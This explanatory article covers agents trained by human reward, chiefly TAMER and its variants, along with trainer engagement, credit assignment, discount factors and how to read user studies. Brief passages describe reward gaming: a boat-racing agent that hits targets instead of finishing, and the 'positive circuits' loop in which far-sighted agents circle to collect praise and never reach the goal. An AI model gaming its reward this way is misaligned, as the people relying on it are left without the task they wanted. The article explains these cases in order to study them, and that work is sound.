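# Keeping human trainers engaged when agents learn from their reward: TAMER and the user studies

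## What is training by human reward, and why does it depend on attention?

In training by human reward, a person (the trainer) teaches a computer program or robot (the learner) by watching it act and sending it positive or negative numbers, usually by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The learner changes its behaviour to earn more approval. The method borrows from clicker training, in which an animal trainer pairs the sound of a clicker with food, then uses the click alone to mark good behaviour. In the early 2000s researchers tried training by human reward on robotic and simulated dogs, and on Cobot, a software character in an online text world whose users could type verbs to reward or punish it. Much of the later work on keeping trainers involved uses TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework in which the learner predicts the trainer's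 reward and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

### Agents, rewards and the person at the keyboard

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner, called the *agent*, finds out by trial which behaviour earns the most reward. A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment, an *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward* is a number the agent receives as feedback on how well it is doing. The number can be negative, so the word covers punishment too.

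Tetris, a video game in which the player fits falling pieces into complete rows, illustrates these terms. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) describe the state of the board to their agent with 46 numbers, including the height of each column and the number of holes. An action is a choice of where the falling piece will come to rest. Placing one piece takes one *time step*.

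In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer writes a *reward function*, R(s, a), which gives the reward for action a in state s. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent on a grid that receives −1 for every time step and 1 on reaching its goal, so that the shortest route scores best. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, write this sum, starting from time t, as

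G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 1 the agent weighs distant rewards almost as heavily as the next one. With γ at 0 it considers the next reward alone, and researchers call such an agent *myopic*.

A programmed reward function returns a number at every step for as long as the computer runs, though the number may carry little information. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) mentions a checkers program whose reward is 0 until the game ends. That 0 still has a fixed meaning, because the designer decided that nothing before the end of the game should count.

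A human trainer presses a key when she chooses to, and a little late, because she first has to see the action and judge it. The agent must then work out which of its recent actions she meant, a problem known as *credit assignment*. When she presses nothing, she may be content, undecided, reading her messages or out of the room, and the keyboard signal is the same in all four cases. But one press can convey more than a programmed reward does. Knox and colleagues point out that a trainer may punish a checkers move that loses no piece, because she can foresee that it will lose the game.

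Training by human reward depends on attention because an agent whose only reward comes from its trainer learns nothing new about what she wants while she looks away, though some systems combine her reward with a programmed one so that the agent can keep learning without her. Trainers do look away, and according to Li, Dibeklioglu and colleagues, earlier research found that people reward often at the start of training and very rarely afterwards. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, list limited patience and inconsistent input among the difficulties of learning from a human teacher, and note that standard machine learning methods were not designed for such a teacher.

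### Why use a person at all?

Human reward is still useful because often nobody can write a reward function, or nobody can write a good one. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a boat-racing agent that exploited a loophole in its reward function: it earned its highest reward by hitting special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish. Anyone watching could have seen that this wouldn't win the race, and could have punished the agent without knowing the code.

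The trainer doesn't need to know how to program or be able to do the task herself. Flying a simulated helicopter takes a pilot's skill, and some robots have more moving parts than a simple controller can handle, but many people who could operate neither can tell when one is doing badly. Knox and colleagues put it as "Everyone's a critic". They also suggest that judging an agent takes less mental effort than controlling it. This is plausible, but it was a conjecture then, and *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, by Li, Hung and colleagues, quotes a later paper by Knox and Stone that still presents it as speculation.

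Another reason to use human reward is that agents starting from nothing often need hundreds of attempts at a task, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. Faster computers help little when each attempt takes place in the physical world. A robotic car, for example, cannot learn the bends of a mountain road by driving off it a thousand times. A person who already knows which behaviour looks hopeless can steer the agent away from it early.

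There are other ways to pass on what a person knows, and Poole and Lee sort most of them by what she has to do:

- In *demonstration* she performs the task and the agent copies her. Each example contains a complete answer, but she must be able to produce it, and an agent that only imitates cannot do much better than its teacher.
- In *action advice* she names a good action for a given situation. One piece of advice says more than one reward, since "not that" leaves open what to do instead. She has to know the better action, though, and the agent has to understand her. In 2009 this second condition usually meant a scripting language or sentences that researchers had labelled by hand, an obstacle that language models have since largely removed.
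- In *pairwise preference* she looks at two actions, or two recorded stretches of behaviour, and says which she likes better. She can do this afterwards and in batches, and since someone asks her for each judgement, an unanswered question is at least visible as such. The answer is relative: of two bad attempts, one still wins.

Training an agent by human reward requires less skill than demonstrating the task and less knowledge than giving advice, but someone has to watch the agent while it acts.

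### Two directions of information

If training depends on the trainer's attention, one remedy is to give the trainer something worth attending to. In their 2015 study, Li and colleagues argue for a two-way exchange like the one in a classroom, where the teacher grades the student and the student's questions show the teacher what the student doesn't understand. In their design, the trainer judges the agent's actions and the agent displays information about its own learning, which might help the trainer decide what to judge next or simply keep the trainer interested.

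The idea is older than TAMER. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) built a video game to see how people reward and punish a learning agent. They then proposed letting people give guidance as well as feedback, and giving the agent "transparency behaviors" that reveal something of its learning process. In later work, they used the agent's gaze to show when it was uncertain and what it might do next.

The literature tends to use "feedback" both for what the person sends to the agent and for what the agent sends to the person, which can be confusing. It is clearer to call the first *reward* and the second *information*. *Informative behaviour* then means anything the agent does or displays to tell the trainer about its learning. One kind of information already has a settled name, *socio-competitive feedback*, and tells the trainer how her agent ranks against other people's. Li, Whiteson and colleagues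 (2017), in *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward*, supplied it through a leaderboard that the trainer could look at and messages that told her how her agent compared with others.

### Engagement, accuracy and performance

To find out whether such information holds a trainer's attention, Li and colleagues measure *engagement*, which they define as the depth of a trainer's participation. They record how long she trains, how many rewards she gives and how often she gives them.

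Each of these measures can be defined in more than one way. Duration can mean minutes or time steps, which can differ in Tetris because the trainer can change how fast the pieces fall. The number of rewards can mean the number of key presses or the number of time steps with at least one press. If a trainer presses the approval key five times for one good placement, that adds five to the first count and one to the second. For frequency, the 2015 study counts presses in successive blocks of 200 time steps, which shows how the rate of rewarding changes over a training run.

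These numbers don't measure the *accuracy* of the trainer's rewards, which is whether she approves of good actions and disapproves of bad ones. The earlier conference paper on the same experiment listed both the quantity and the quality of rewards as things to measure, but the 2015 definition of engagement leaves out quality. Quality is hard to measure directly because doing so would require an independent assessment of every action she judged. Her standard may also change over time. Knox and colleagues observed informally that trainers usually accept a range of policies as good enough, and they suggest that the range may widen when a trainer gets bored.

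The agent's *performance* is a third concept and, unlike the other two, it has a score. The 2015 study measured *offline performance* by saving a copy of each agent every 200 time steps, having each copy play 20 games with no further training, and counting the lines it cleared per game. Testing a saved copy separates what the agent has learned from whatever the trainer is doing at the time.

An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. A woman trains a simulated robot to carry a full cup of water across a room. During training, the robot alternates between a slow walk, which keeps the cup level, and a fast walk, which spills the water. Afterwards it will use whichever walk has the higher average reward. On Monday she watches the cup and judges ten crossings, giving +1 to each of the five slow ones and −1 to each of the five fast ones, so the robot learns to walk slowly. On Tuesday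 she trains a fresh copy of the robot, and the screen now shows a running count of the rewards she has given. She wants the count to climb, so she judges forty crossings at a glance, mostly by how briskly the robot gets across. She gives +1 to sixteen of the twenty fast crossings and −1 to the other four, an average of +0.6. She gives +1 to nine of the twenty slow crossings and −1 to the other eleven, an average of −0.1. She has given four times as many rewards as on Monday, but the robot now walks fast and spills the water.

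More reward can help if it stays accurate, because the agent then has judgements on more situations to learn from. But a rise in engagement is evidence about the trainer, so we have to test the agent to know whether it learned better.

### Reading the results

The user studies compare groups of trainers. The *control condition* is the group that trains without the feature under study. In the 2015 experiment, 16 people trained a Tetris agent through the ordinary TAMER screen, while two other groups saw the same screen with an added chart. The researchers assigned people to groups at random so that patience, free time and fondness for Tetris should even out between them, though with groups this small they may not even out very well. The researchers also had to drop 19 of their 70 recruits, who had never started training or had come back under the wrong identity, and removing people after assignment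 can make the groups less balanced.

The *mean* is the average, and the *median* is the value for the person in the middle of the ranking. They differ a good deal when a few people are extreme, as is often the case among trainers. If five trainers last 100, 120, 150, 200 and 5,000 time steps, the mean is 1,114 and the median is 150. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014), the group that received messages about their agents' rank had a higher mean training time than the group with only a leaderboard, but a lower median. Whether the messages made people train longer therefore depends on whether we are asking about the typical trainer or a persistent few.

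A *p value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the feature had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A study with 16 people per group can easily miss a real effect, so a p of 0.20 does not show that the feature has no effect.

Most tests are two-tailed, meaning they count surprising differences in either direction. A *one-tailed test* counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. This halves the p value when the result falls on the predicted side, so a two-tailed 0.08 becomes a significant 0.04. The 2015 study used one-tailed tests because each of its hypotheses predicted a direction. That choice is legitimate, but it makes significance easier to reach, and a one-tailed test for improvement cannot establish that a feature did harm.

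Finally, *r* measures how strong a relation is, whereas p measures only how surprising it would be under chance. These studies use r in two ways. As Pearson's correlation, it runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together. Among the trainers who saw a chart of their agent's score in 2015, those with higher marks on an empathy questionnaire pressed the reward keys more often (r = 0.60, p = 0.024). That finding comes from a table of 24 correlations, and chance alone would on average give about one of the 24 a p value below 0.05. As an *effect size* for the difference between two groups, r usually comes from a test that ranks all the trainers together. Researchers divide the test's standardised score by the square root of the number of people. By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. In a very large study, even a small r can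 have a tiny p value.

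## How does a TAMER agent learn from a trainer's reward?

Li and colleagues built the agents in their engagement studies on TAMER, a framework that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed at the University of Texas at Austin. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) treats a trainer's approval or disapproval as a label on the action she has just watched. Once she has labelled enough actions, the agent can predict how she would label one she hasn't judged, and it takes the action it predicts she would approve of most.

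*Supervised learning* means learning to predict labels from labelled examples, as spam filters do. It is generally easier than reinforcement learning, where an agent may have to work out which of all its past actions led to a reward. Knox and Stone warn against classing their 2008 algorithm as reinforcement learning, although researchers who write about human reward usually do.

A TAMER agent tries to predict H(s, a), the reward that the trainer would give for action a in state s. Nobody, including the trainer, can write this function down. The agent's estimate of it is the *human-reward model*, Ĥ(s, a). The agent has no programmed reward function, so the trainer alone decides which actions are correct, and she can change her mind.

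### The learning loop

At every time step the agent does the following:

1. It observes the state s.
2. It computes Ĥ(s, a) for each available action and takes the action with the highest value.
3. It collects the reward h that the trainer has sent since the last time step.
4. It works out which recent action, or actions, the reward refers to.
5. If h is not zero, it adjusts Ĥ so that the prediction for those actions moves towards h.

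The framework leaves the form of Ĥ to the designer. Knox and Stone's first agents use a linear model, which describes a state and an action by a list of numbers called *features*, f₁, f₂ and so on, and gives each feature a weight. The prediction is the weighted sum

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

and learning means changing the weights. After a reward h, the agent computes

error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

w_i ← w_i + α × error × f_i

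where α is the *step size*, a small positive number that sets how far one reward can move the weights. The rule is a form of *gradient descent*: it shifts each weight in the direction that shrinks the error, and shifts it most where the feature was largest.

Take an agent with two actions and one feature for each. A feature is 1 when the agent takes its action and 0 otherwise, so the prediction for an action is simply that action's weight. The weights are 0.2 and 0.3, and the step size is 0.2. The agent takes the second action, since 0.3 is the higher prediction, and the trainer gives it −1. The error is −1 − 0.3 = −1.3, and the new weight is

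0.3 + 0.2 × (−1.3) × 1 = 0.04

The first weight stays at 0.2 because its feature was 0. Next time, the agent compares 0.2 with 0.04 and switches to the first action. If the trainer approves with +1, the first weight rises to 0.36, and another +1 takes it to 0.488. Each further approval raises the weight less, because the prediction is getting closer to the +1 she gives.

The second action's weight is still far from −1 when the agent switches. This does no harm, because the agent only needs Ĥ to rank the actions as the trainer would. The agent also switches without any random experimentation. Most reinforcement learning agents have to try a random action now and then to discover better ones. A TAMER agent doesn't need to, as long as the trainer punishes actions she doesn't want, because repeated punishment lowers an action's predicted reward until another action's is higher. The method fails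 when there is a better action that the trainer doesn't know about, because she has no reason to punish the adequate one and the agent keeps taking it.

Small, repeated adjustments also suit a trainer whose standards change. Someone teaching a beginner may at first reward anything that isn't a disaster and later expect better performance for the same reward. Knox and Stone therefore call for a learning method that gives recent rewards more influence than old ones, as gradient descent with a fixed step size does. They had not measured whether trainers' standards rise this way.

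In the fifth operation, the agent does not update its model when the reward is zero, because the trainer may have looked away or left. It continues to act on the current model.

### Working out which action she meant

The example assumed that the agent could match the −1 to the right action, which is reasonable in a slow task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, judge that a trainer can label single actions when several seconds pass between them, but not when there are several actions per second. Their fast task was Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has usually made several more moves by the time a trainer has seen a bad one, judged it and pressed a key.

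The agent deals with this by dividing the credit for each reward among recent time steps, in proportion to how likely each one is to be the target. The designer picks a probability density f(x) for the trainer's delay, where x is the number of seconds between the action and the reward. A time step that began t₂ seconds before the reward and ended t₁ seconds before it receives the credit

c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = t₁ to x = t₂

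Each time step's credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step, so the credits for all the steps add up to 1. Knox and Stone set f, the probability density of the trainer's response delay, to zero below 0.2 seconds because people cannot respond faster than that.

Suppose a reward arrives at 1.0 seconds, each time step lasts 0.2 seconds, and the trainer's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, the range used for Mountain Car. The trainer must then have been reacting to something that happened between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. The time steps from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.8 each receive half the credit. The step from 0.8 to 1.0 is too recent to receive any, and steps before 0.4 are too old.

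To update the model, the agent multiplies the features of each step by its credit, adds up the results and treats the total as a single example. If the agent with weights 0.2 and 0.3 took its first action in one of the two credited steps and its second action in the other, both features in the total are 0.5 and the prediction is 0.25. A reward of −1 gives an error of −1.25, and each weight falls by 0.125, to 0.075 and 0.175. The trainer objected to only one action, but both weights fell equally, so the agent still prefers the second action. If that was the one she disliked, she will have to punish it again. Over many rewards, the agent learns which action is bad, because that action keeps appearing in the interval before a punishment while the actions around it vary.

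This relies on the trainer reacting at roughly the speed the designer assumed. If she is half watching and presses the key two seconds after a bad move in Mountain Car, the agent assigns the negative reward to whatever the car was doing between 1.4 and 1.8 seconds after that move. A distracted trainer can therefore give less accurate rewards without giving fewer of them.

### The Tetris agent

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris, and Li and colleagues later used the same game. In both versions, the agent acts by choosing a placement for the piece from a list of legal ones, instead of moving and rotating the piece as it falls. Other researchers had set up Tetris for learning programs in the same way. The agent takes less than one action per second, which gives the trainer time to judge each one.

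In 2008 the agent described the board, which is 10 columns wide and 20 rows high, by 22 features, including the height of each column, the difference in height between neighbouring columns and the number of holes. Li and colleagues' later version has 46. To compare placements, the agent computes the board each one would produce, with any full rows removed, and subtracts the current features from the new ones. These differences are the inputs to Ĥ. A placement that leaves two new holes and raises one column by three therefore gives Ĥ much the same inputs wherever on the board it happens. A trainer who punishes a few hole-making placements early on teaches the agent something about holes in general, which is a large part of why it learns so fast.

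Nine people trained the agent, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four who had never studied computer science. By the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone set this beside the published results of programs that learned Tetris from its score:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best lines per game | Games needed for the best |
|---|---|---|---|
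| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

Knox and Stone report that the TAMER agents reached a modest standard more than ten times faster than the other methods, but that the best of the other methods ended up almost nine thousand times better. They suspected that TAMER's lower final performance came from the fixed step size, or from a linear model that could rank placements well enough to play but could not capture a person's rewards exactly. By 2010 they had an improved agent. In a short demonstration paper, *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, they put its final performance at five to ten times the earlier figure, though they call this anecdotal.

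The speed comparison also needs caution. The figures for the other methods come from other people's papers, so the programs did not run side by side under the same conditions. One group had rejected a version of relational reinforcement learning that cleared about 42 lines in its third game, because it soon forgot what it had learned. According to the 2009 paper, each TAMER trainer practised for two complete training runs, and the published scores come from the third. Counting games also leaves out the trainer's time, which is the scarce resource here. Comparing three attempts with 120 is right for a robot that wears out or a car that can crash, but the difference matters much less for a video game that a computer can play all night.

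Most trainers stopped giving reward by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. The amount of reward per game had peaked in the third game and then dropped sharply, although the games lasted about as long as before. From the sixth game on, most agents played with a model that no longer changed.

The results in Mountain Car were less dramatic. Nineteen people trained agents for three runs of 20 attempts each, and Knox and Stone compared the second and third runs with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that suits this task. They tuned one Sarsa agent to do well over 3 attempts and another to do well over 20. On average, the TAMER agents did better than the Sarsa agent tuned for 3 attempts throughout. They also did better than the one tuned for 20 for about five attempts, after which it caught up. The agents of the five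 best trainers stayed ahead of both Sarsa agents, while those of the five worst did somewhat worse than the one tuned for 20 attempts.

### Why the agent ignores the future

A TAMER agent is myopic, with a discount factor γ of 0. This would be a serious fault in most reinforcement learning. A chess program that considered only its next move would take every pawn it could and lose. Designers who program a reward function rarely set γ below 0.9.

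Knox and Stone set the discount factor to 0 because they assume that the trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when she rewards it. If she gives +1 to a Tetris placement that clears no lines but leaves a tidy gap for a long piece, her reward already reflects what she expects to happen later. Adding her future rewards would count those effects twice. The assumption also makes learning much easier, because the only delay between an action and its reward is her reaction time.

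A second argument for myopia is that people tend to give more positive reward than negative. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents cleared fewer than 10 lines per game had given more positive reward. Thomaz and Breazeal had found the same pattern in a virtual kitchen, where 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when the agents were at their worst.

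A generous trainer is a problem for an agent that looks far ahead. Suppose a robot stands ten steps from a door, and its trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away. The session ends when the robot reaches the door. Walking straight there earns 10. Stepping forward and back earns 0.5 per pair of steps, so the robot matches that total after 20 pairs and can keep earning more. With γ = 1, the agent maximises its total reward by never reaching the door. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem. A myopic agent considers only the reward for its next step, so it chooses +1 over −0.5 and walks to the door.

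Discounting the future a little doesn't remove the problem. With γ = 0.99, a loop that brings in an average of 0.5 per step is worth

0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

and a trainer who hands out single points may never make the goal worth as much as that. She could avoid the trap by making sure that no loop in the whole task ever pays, but she would have to be very stern, and most people aren't.

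### Testing different discount factors

Knox and Stone tested the argument about loops in two ways. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they first reused the data from the 19 Mountain Car trainers. They built a fixed model Ĥ from each person's rewards, then trained reinforcement learning agents with that model as the reward function, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts of up to 400 time steps.

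At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top. At γ = 0.99, 18 models did this badly. The agents were still learning, since with every model they collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, while doing worse at the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents and saw each go round in circles.

These people had been training a myopic agent, and they might have given different rewards to a far-sighted one, as the paper acknowledges. In the second experiment, therefore, people trained agents that already used the discount factor under test. The task was a maze of 30 squares with a shortest path of 19 moves. The trainers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs, and each was randomly assigned an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training ended when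 the agent had reached the goal five times or had taken 300 steps.

Success fell as γ rose. Far fewer agents reached the goal all five times at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 (p = 0.0006), and the difference between 0 and 0.9 was also significant (p = 0.03). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant (p = 0.44), but with groups of 7 to 10 people, this is only weak evidence that the two perform alike. Knox and Stone then searched the 42 reward models for loops that yield net positive reward, and found at least one in 35 of them.

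The trainers did adapt, as the objection predicted. At γ = 0 every trainer gave mostly positive reward, and at 0.99 and above most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that the robot responded little to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. But the trainers didn't adapt enough, and in every group the agents that never reached the goal were trained by the people with the highest ratio of positive to negative reward.

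Knox and Stone excluded three trainers from these results for giving hardly any reward. That is sensible in a study of discounting, but those trainers would matter most in a study of engagement.

### When looking ahead helps

Because a myopic agent never learns the goal of the task, the trainer has to tell it what to do in every kind of situation, which Knox and Stone describe as micromanaging. An agent that understood the goal could work out some of the steps itself and would need less attention.

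Looping earns the agent more reward only because reaching the goal ends the session and the agent's supply of reward. In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone removed this penalty by making the task *continuing*, which means that the agent reappears at the start when it reaches the goal, and the rewards from the next trip count towards the value of finishing this one. Their agent, VI-TAMER, learns Ĥ in the usual way but also recalculates the long-term value of every square in the maze about 40 times per time step.

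With 107 trainers and the same five discount factors, the pattern of the earlier experiment disappeared. Agents with γ below 1 did about equally well, and those with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone then asked what else the successful agents had learned, by putting them in situations where the trained route was no use:

- They started each agent from ten squares off the best path. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 found the goal from every one of these squares, and agents with lower discount factors managed it less often. Some of the difference may come from which squares each agent had happened to visit during training.
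- They blocked the best path just before the goal. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way round. One of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at lower values.

A far-sighted agent can therefore learn more from the same kind of reward, and might in principle find a better way to do the task than its trainer knows. But the maze has only 30 squares, and in a task of realistic size the agent cannot keep recalculating the value of every state. It has to concentrate on the states it could reach soon. Knox and Stone tried this in the same maze, with an agent that planned by simulating 40-step trips from its current square. The median number of steps before it first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250.

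They again attribute this to trainers giving mostly positive reward. Every state starts with a value of zero, and positive reward raises the values of the states near the agent. Familiar squares then have higher values than unknown ones, so the agent stays among them. The trainer can't correct this by rewarding the squares near the goal, because she can only reward what the agent does, and it never goes there.

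Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, tried to get such an agent out of its corner. They decided against starting every state with a high value, which would make the agent explore everywhere, because an agent that explores for long doesn't respond to its trainer and may frustrate or exhaust her. Instead, the trainer first steers the agent to the goal once. The agent infers a rough reward function from that demonstration and uses it as the starting point for Ĥ, and then she trains it by reward as usual. In the 30-square maze, the demonstration reduced the number of rewards the agent needed to find the shortest path.

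One of the researchers did all the training in that study, ten times per setting, so it shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how ordinary users would fare. This trainer was also an exception to the rule about generous trainers, as between 75 and 82 per cent of the rewards given to the plain TAMER agent were negative, depending on the discount factor. An expert who accepts only the shortest path may punish much more than someone trying the task for the first time.

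### Adding a programmed reward

Human reward quickly brings an agent to a decent standard, and a programmed reward can take the agent much further over thousands of attempts. Knox and Stone later combined the two in a line of work called TAMER+RL. In their 2010 demonstration paper, they announced a systematic test of several ways to join TAMER to Sarsa(λ), with the agent learning first from the trainer and then from the programmed reward. In 2012 they published a version in which the agent receives both kinds of reward at the same time.

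The simplest combination would be to add the two rewards together, as Thomaz and Breazeal did. Knox and Stone object that the numbers mean different things. A programmed reward records what happened in one time step, and the agent has to add up many of them to find out whether an action was wise. The trainer's reward is already a verdict on the action. One way to respect the difference is to let the agent learn a long-term value Q(s, a) from the programmed reward alone, and to bring in the trainer only when it chooses, by taking the action with the highest

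Q(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a)

where β sets how much her opinion counts. If β shrinks over time, she guides the agent while it knows nothing and has less say once it has experience of its own.

This arrangement suits a trainer who tires, since the agent can keep improving after she leaves. But it requires somebody to write a reward function, and the lack of a good one was the main reason for using a trainer.

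### Training a physical robot

TAMER's early tests were all in simulation. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal then applied it to Nexi, a wheeled robot at the MIT Media Lab. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still, and its only inputs were the distance and direction of an object the trainer carried. The trainer gave reward with a presentation remote that had one button for +1 and one for −1. Another button switched learning on and off, so the trainer could let the robot run without it learning from the absence of reward.

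Knox taught the robot, Nexi, five behaviours by changing only the rewards. In one, Nexi drove up to the object. In another, it stopped about two feet away, the distance people keep in conversation. In a third, which the researchers called a toy tantrum, it turned from side to side until it got the object back. Driving up to the object took 27 minutes of active training, and the other four took 5 to 10 minutes each. He taught it first, with less practice and by what he later considered a worse strategy, so the extra time doesn't show that it was harder.

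The only trainer had designed the algorithm himself, but several sessions still failed. Nearly all the failures happened because the robot's record of its current action or the object's position didn't match what he saw. The robot took a moment to start moving after it chose a new action, so a reward for the movement he saw could be credited to the wrong action. The researchers fixed this by making each action last longer. More often, he carried the object out of range of the cameras that tracked it. The robot continued as if the object were still in its last known place, while he based his rewards on a position it couldn't detect. An alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object solved the problem, and he then taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions. Even with his full attention, he couldn't reward the robot accurately without knowing what it was responding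 to.

### Deep TAMER

A linear model needs someone to choose good features, as earlier researchers had done for Tetris. If the agent sees only a picture of the screen, a single pixel is almost useless for judging whether an action was good. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a *deep neural network*, which has many layers of adjustable weights and can build its own features from raw input.

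Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on the Atari video game *Bowling*. The agent receives the two latest screen images, 51,200 numbers in all, and acts about 20 times per second. Its deep neural network would normally need far more examples than one person can supply. One way they reduced this need was to train the first part of the network before any human training. They let the agent play at random and trained this part to compress each pair of images into 100 numbers from which a second network could rebuild the images. The first part then stays fixed, so the trainer's rewards only have to adjust the small network on top.

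The second device is a *replay buffer*, which stores all the rewards so far and the actions they might refer to. The agent updates its model whenever a new reward arrives, and also every 10 time steps with examples from the buffer. Trainers gave a reward about once every 25 time steps, so most of the learning came from old rewards. Replay lets the agent learn more from each key press, but it adds no information about situations that the trainer never judged. It also weakens the emphasis on recent rewards that Knox and Stone wanted for trainers whose standards rise, because early rewards stay in the buffer permanently.

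Credit assignment also changed. The agent allows for a delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds between an action and the trainer's reward, which covers 76 time steps at this speed. It treats the full reward as a label for each of the 76 actions, rather than dividing the reward among them, and gives each label a small weight in the update.

Nine people each played two games of *Bowling*, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes, and by the end they had passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents outscored their trainers, and the other three matched them. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two leading deep reinforcement learning methods of the time also made no progress in 15 minutes, and even with days of training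 such methods scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270.

*Bowling* is a favourable case for a human trainer. Its score changes only after a ball has rolled down the lane, which gives a program very little to learn from, while a person can see at once that the ball is heading for the gutter. The 15 minutes also exclude the time spent on random play and on training the first part of the network. Experimenters supervised the trainers throughout a short session, so the result shows what an agent can learn from people who keep paying attention, but the experiment didn't measure how long they would have done so without supervision.

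Later methods differ from TAMER in several ways. COACH, a 2017 method, assumes that a trainer judges an action relative to the agent's usual behavior, so her reward for the same action shrinks as the agent improves. Also in 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced live reward with pairwise preferences. Their method needed around 10 million time steps in a simulator, but such preferences later became a standard way to train language models. Among systems that still learn from a live trainer, GUIDE replaces occasional key presses with a continuous signal, and others try to infer the trainer's reward from her facial expressions.

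## When do trainers stop giving reward, and what does the agent learn then?

Trainers usually give less reward as training goes on, though some give more. A decline can have several causes, and the cause determines what the agent should learn from time steps without reward.

### How reward changed in three studies

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe five months in which users trained Cobot, a software character in an online text world. Cobot spent most of its time in a public chat room that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, starting a word game, introducing two users to each other or keeping quiet. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and Cobot counted verbs like "hug" and "spank" as weaker forms of reward and punishment. It learned each user's tastes separately, so one keen trainer couldn't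 decide how it behaved towards everyone.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about five for every hundred actions. Of these users, 218 responded 20 times or fewer and only 15 responded 50 times or more. One of the 15, whom the researchers call User M, gave 594 responses, nearly a fifth of the total.

The average reward per action fell over the five months. Its average size, ignoring sign, also fell, so users were not simply replacing praise with punishment. Both averages fell even for User M and User S, two devoted trainers whose preferences Cobot had learned. User M wanted word games, and the policy Cobot learned for him chose them 99 per cent of the time. Isbell and colleagues conclude that users see no need to keep rewarding behaviour that already suits them.

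That is plausible, but the researchers don't mention correcting for how often the two users were in the room. If User M logged on less in September than in May, the reward he gave per action would fall even if he treated Cobot the same as before. Their second explanation is that people in this online world valued novelty and tended to find a feature irritating once it was no longer new. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), a longer account of the same experiment, describes a plan to add new actions to keep Cobot "fresh and interesting".

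With Cobot in mind, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal expected reward to decline in their own study, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, but it rose. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in the virtual kitchen where trainers gave mostly positive reward. Trainers dragged the mouse to set a reward between −1 and 1, and could send it at any time. They stopped when they thought Sophie had learned enough, and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone.

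These trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action. The ratio rose over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many were giving about one reward per action or more. In interviews, they said they had come to realise that their rewards were helping, even though Sophie didn't react to them straight away.

The game also let a trainer click on an object and send a reward about that object alone, but the learning algorithm treated these rewards like any others. Many people tried object rewards early on and then gave them up, saying that they "did not seem to be working". So the same people, in the same sessions, came to give more reward overall but fewer object rewards, which tiredness alone would not explain. The evidence is limited because the published trend stops at the third quarter, so it would miss a late decline, and because people who mostly praise will find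 more to praise as the robot improves.

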